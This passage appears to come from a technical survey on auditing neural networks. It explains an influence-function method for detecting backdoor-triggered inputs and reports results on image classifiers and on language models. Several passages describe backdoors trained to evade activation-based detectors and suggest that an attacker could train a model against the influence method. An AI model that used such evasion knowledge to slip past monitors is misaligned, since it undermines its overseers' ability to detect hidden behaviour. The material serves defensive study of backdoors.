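where w\* is the trained weights, ℓ(z; w) is the model's loss (its error) on z with weights w, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves as the weights change. H is enormous for a neural network and often has no inverse. Keenan and colleagues therefore use a newer version that draws many slightly altered copies of the weights and records how the losses change. Their detection score for a new input x is

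score(x) = Agg over z in D of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here D is the trusted set, ŷ is the model's own answer to x, Cov is the covariance across the altered weights, and Agg combines the results for all the trusted examples, usually by averaging. Using the model's own answer means the auditor doesn't need to know the correct one. Auditors usually replace covariance with correlation, which ignores differences in scale. A low score indicates an anomaly.

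Suppose a model uses a weight u for ordinary inputs and a separate weight v to respond to a trigger. Small random changes to u raise and lower the losses on all ordinary inputs together, so the loss on any ordinary input correlates strongly with the losses on the trusted set. The loss on a triggered input depends on v, so its correlation with those losses is near zero. If it depended equally on u and v, and the two weights varied independently by the same amount, the correlation would be 1/√2, about 0.71. An anomaly that shares much of the model's ordinary processing is therefore harder to detect.

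Keenan and colleagues give a more general reason to expect backdoors to stand out. Some changes to the weights quickly damage performance on trusted data, while others barely affect it. They call these sharp and flat directions. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to rely mainly on flat directions. For small changes, the covariance is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where H now describes the loss on the trusted set, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the altered weights stray from the originals. If the gradient for z lies entirely in sharp directions and the gradient for x entirely in flat ones, this expression is zero. In real networks the separation is only partial.

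### Results on images and text

On images, Keenan and colleagues tested small classifiers with 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor attack. They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Neither change counts if it is negative. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success rate from 99% to 5% while lowering accuracy by 3 percentage points scores 0.955. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best version of the influence method that judges each input by itself averaged 0.93. The best rival method, which measures how much predictions vary when the input is altered, averaged 0.83. A version of the influence method that also compares all the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97, but it needs a whole batch of inputs at once.

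These ratings are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the detection threshold that gave each such method its highest rating, which an auditor without examples of the attack could not do. The influence method's lead also shrank when fewer training examples were poisoned. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it averaged 0.63 when it judged inputs one at a time, against 0.59 for the best rival.

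On language models, the influence method had an AUC of at least 0.98 in every test. The table compares it with the best of four detectors that use activations.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
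| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most useful for an auditor, because the triggers were harder for activation detectors to find. But the model in the last row had learned to evade detectors that read activations, and an attacker who knew about the influence method might train a model to evade that instead. All these models also responded to their trigger with an obvious insult, so the results may not carry over to a subtle hidden objective.

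The trusted set also limits the method, because its examples have to come from normal processing as well as have normal outputs. This is hard to establish for a model with an unknown objective. If that objective shapes every answer, the trusted examples will reflect it too, and nothing will look anomalous. The method needs much more computation than an activation detector, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases already flagged by a detector that needs less.

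### Why the input axioms are not responsible

The influence method traces behaviour to trusted examples, while the axioms discussed so far concern how to divide an output among input features or internal parts. Completeness requires scores to sum to a change in output, but the influence method's scores do not have to, and using correlations discards the scale needed for such a sum. The method's success is therefore not evidence for completeness.

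Influence functions also violate implementation invariance, which can be an advantage. For example, networks that output w(x₁ + x₂) and w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ compute the same function when every weight equals 1, so Integrated Gradients gives them identical scores. Adding independent random noise to the weights makes the outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) rise and fall together in the first network, which has one shared weight, but vary independently in the second. Influence functions can thus show whether a network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, even when the two networks' outputs are identical without noise.

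An auditor could use anomaly detection and attribution together. Attribution needs a triggered input, which a detector can flag, and it can then suggest which words or internal parts to change. The table compares what each approach can contribute to an audit.

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | An input on which the hidden factor is active, an output to explain and often a baseline | A score for each word, pixel or other feature | The full rule that combines the features, or a trigger missing from the input |
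| Component attribution | Access to the model's internals, an output to explain and often a contrasting prompt | Scores for internal parts, or a graph of their connections | What a part represents, or whether changing it would have the estimated effect |
| Probes | Access to activations and labelled examples of the state sought | A score for how strongly the activations indicate that state | Whether the state caused the output, or a state outside the training labels |
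| Anomaly detectors | Access to the model's internals and a trusted set of normal examples | A score for how unusual the processing was | What the anomaly means, or hidden behaviour that also affects the trusted set |
| Interventions | Something specific to change and the ability to rerun the model | The measured effect of that change | Causes that the auditor did not test, or parts that can replace the one changed |
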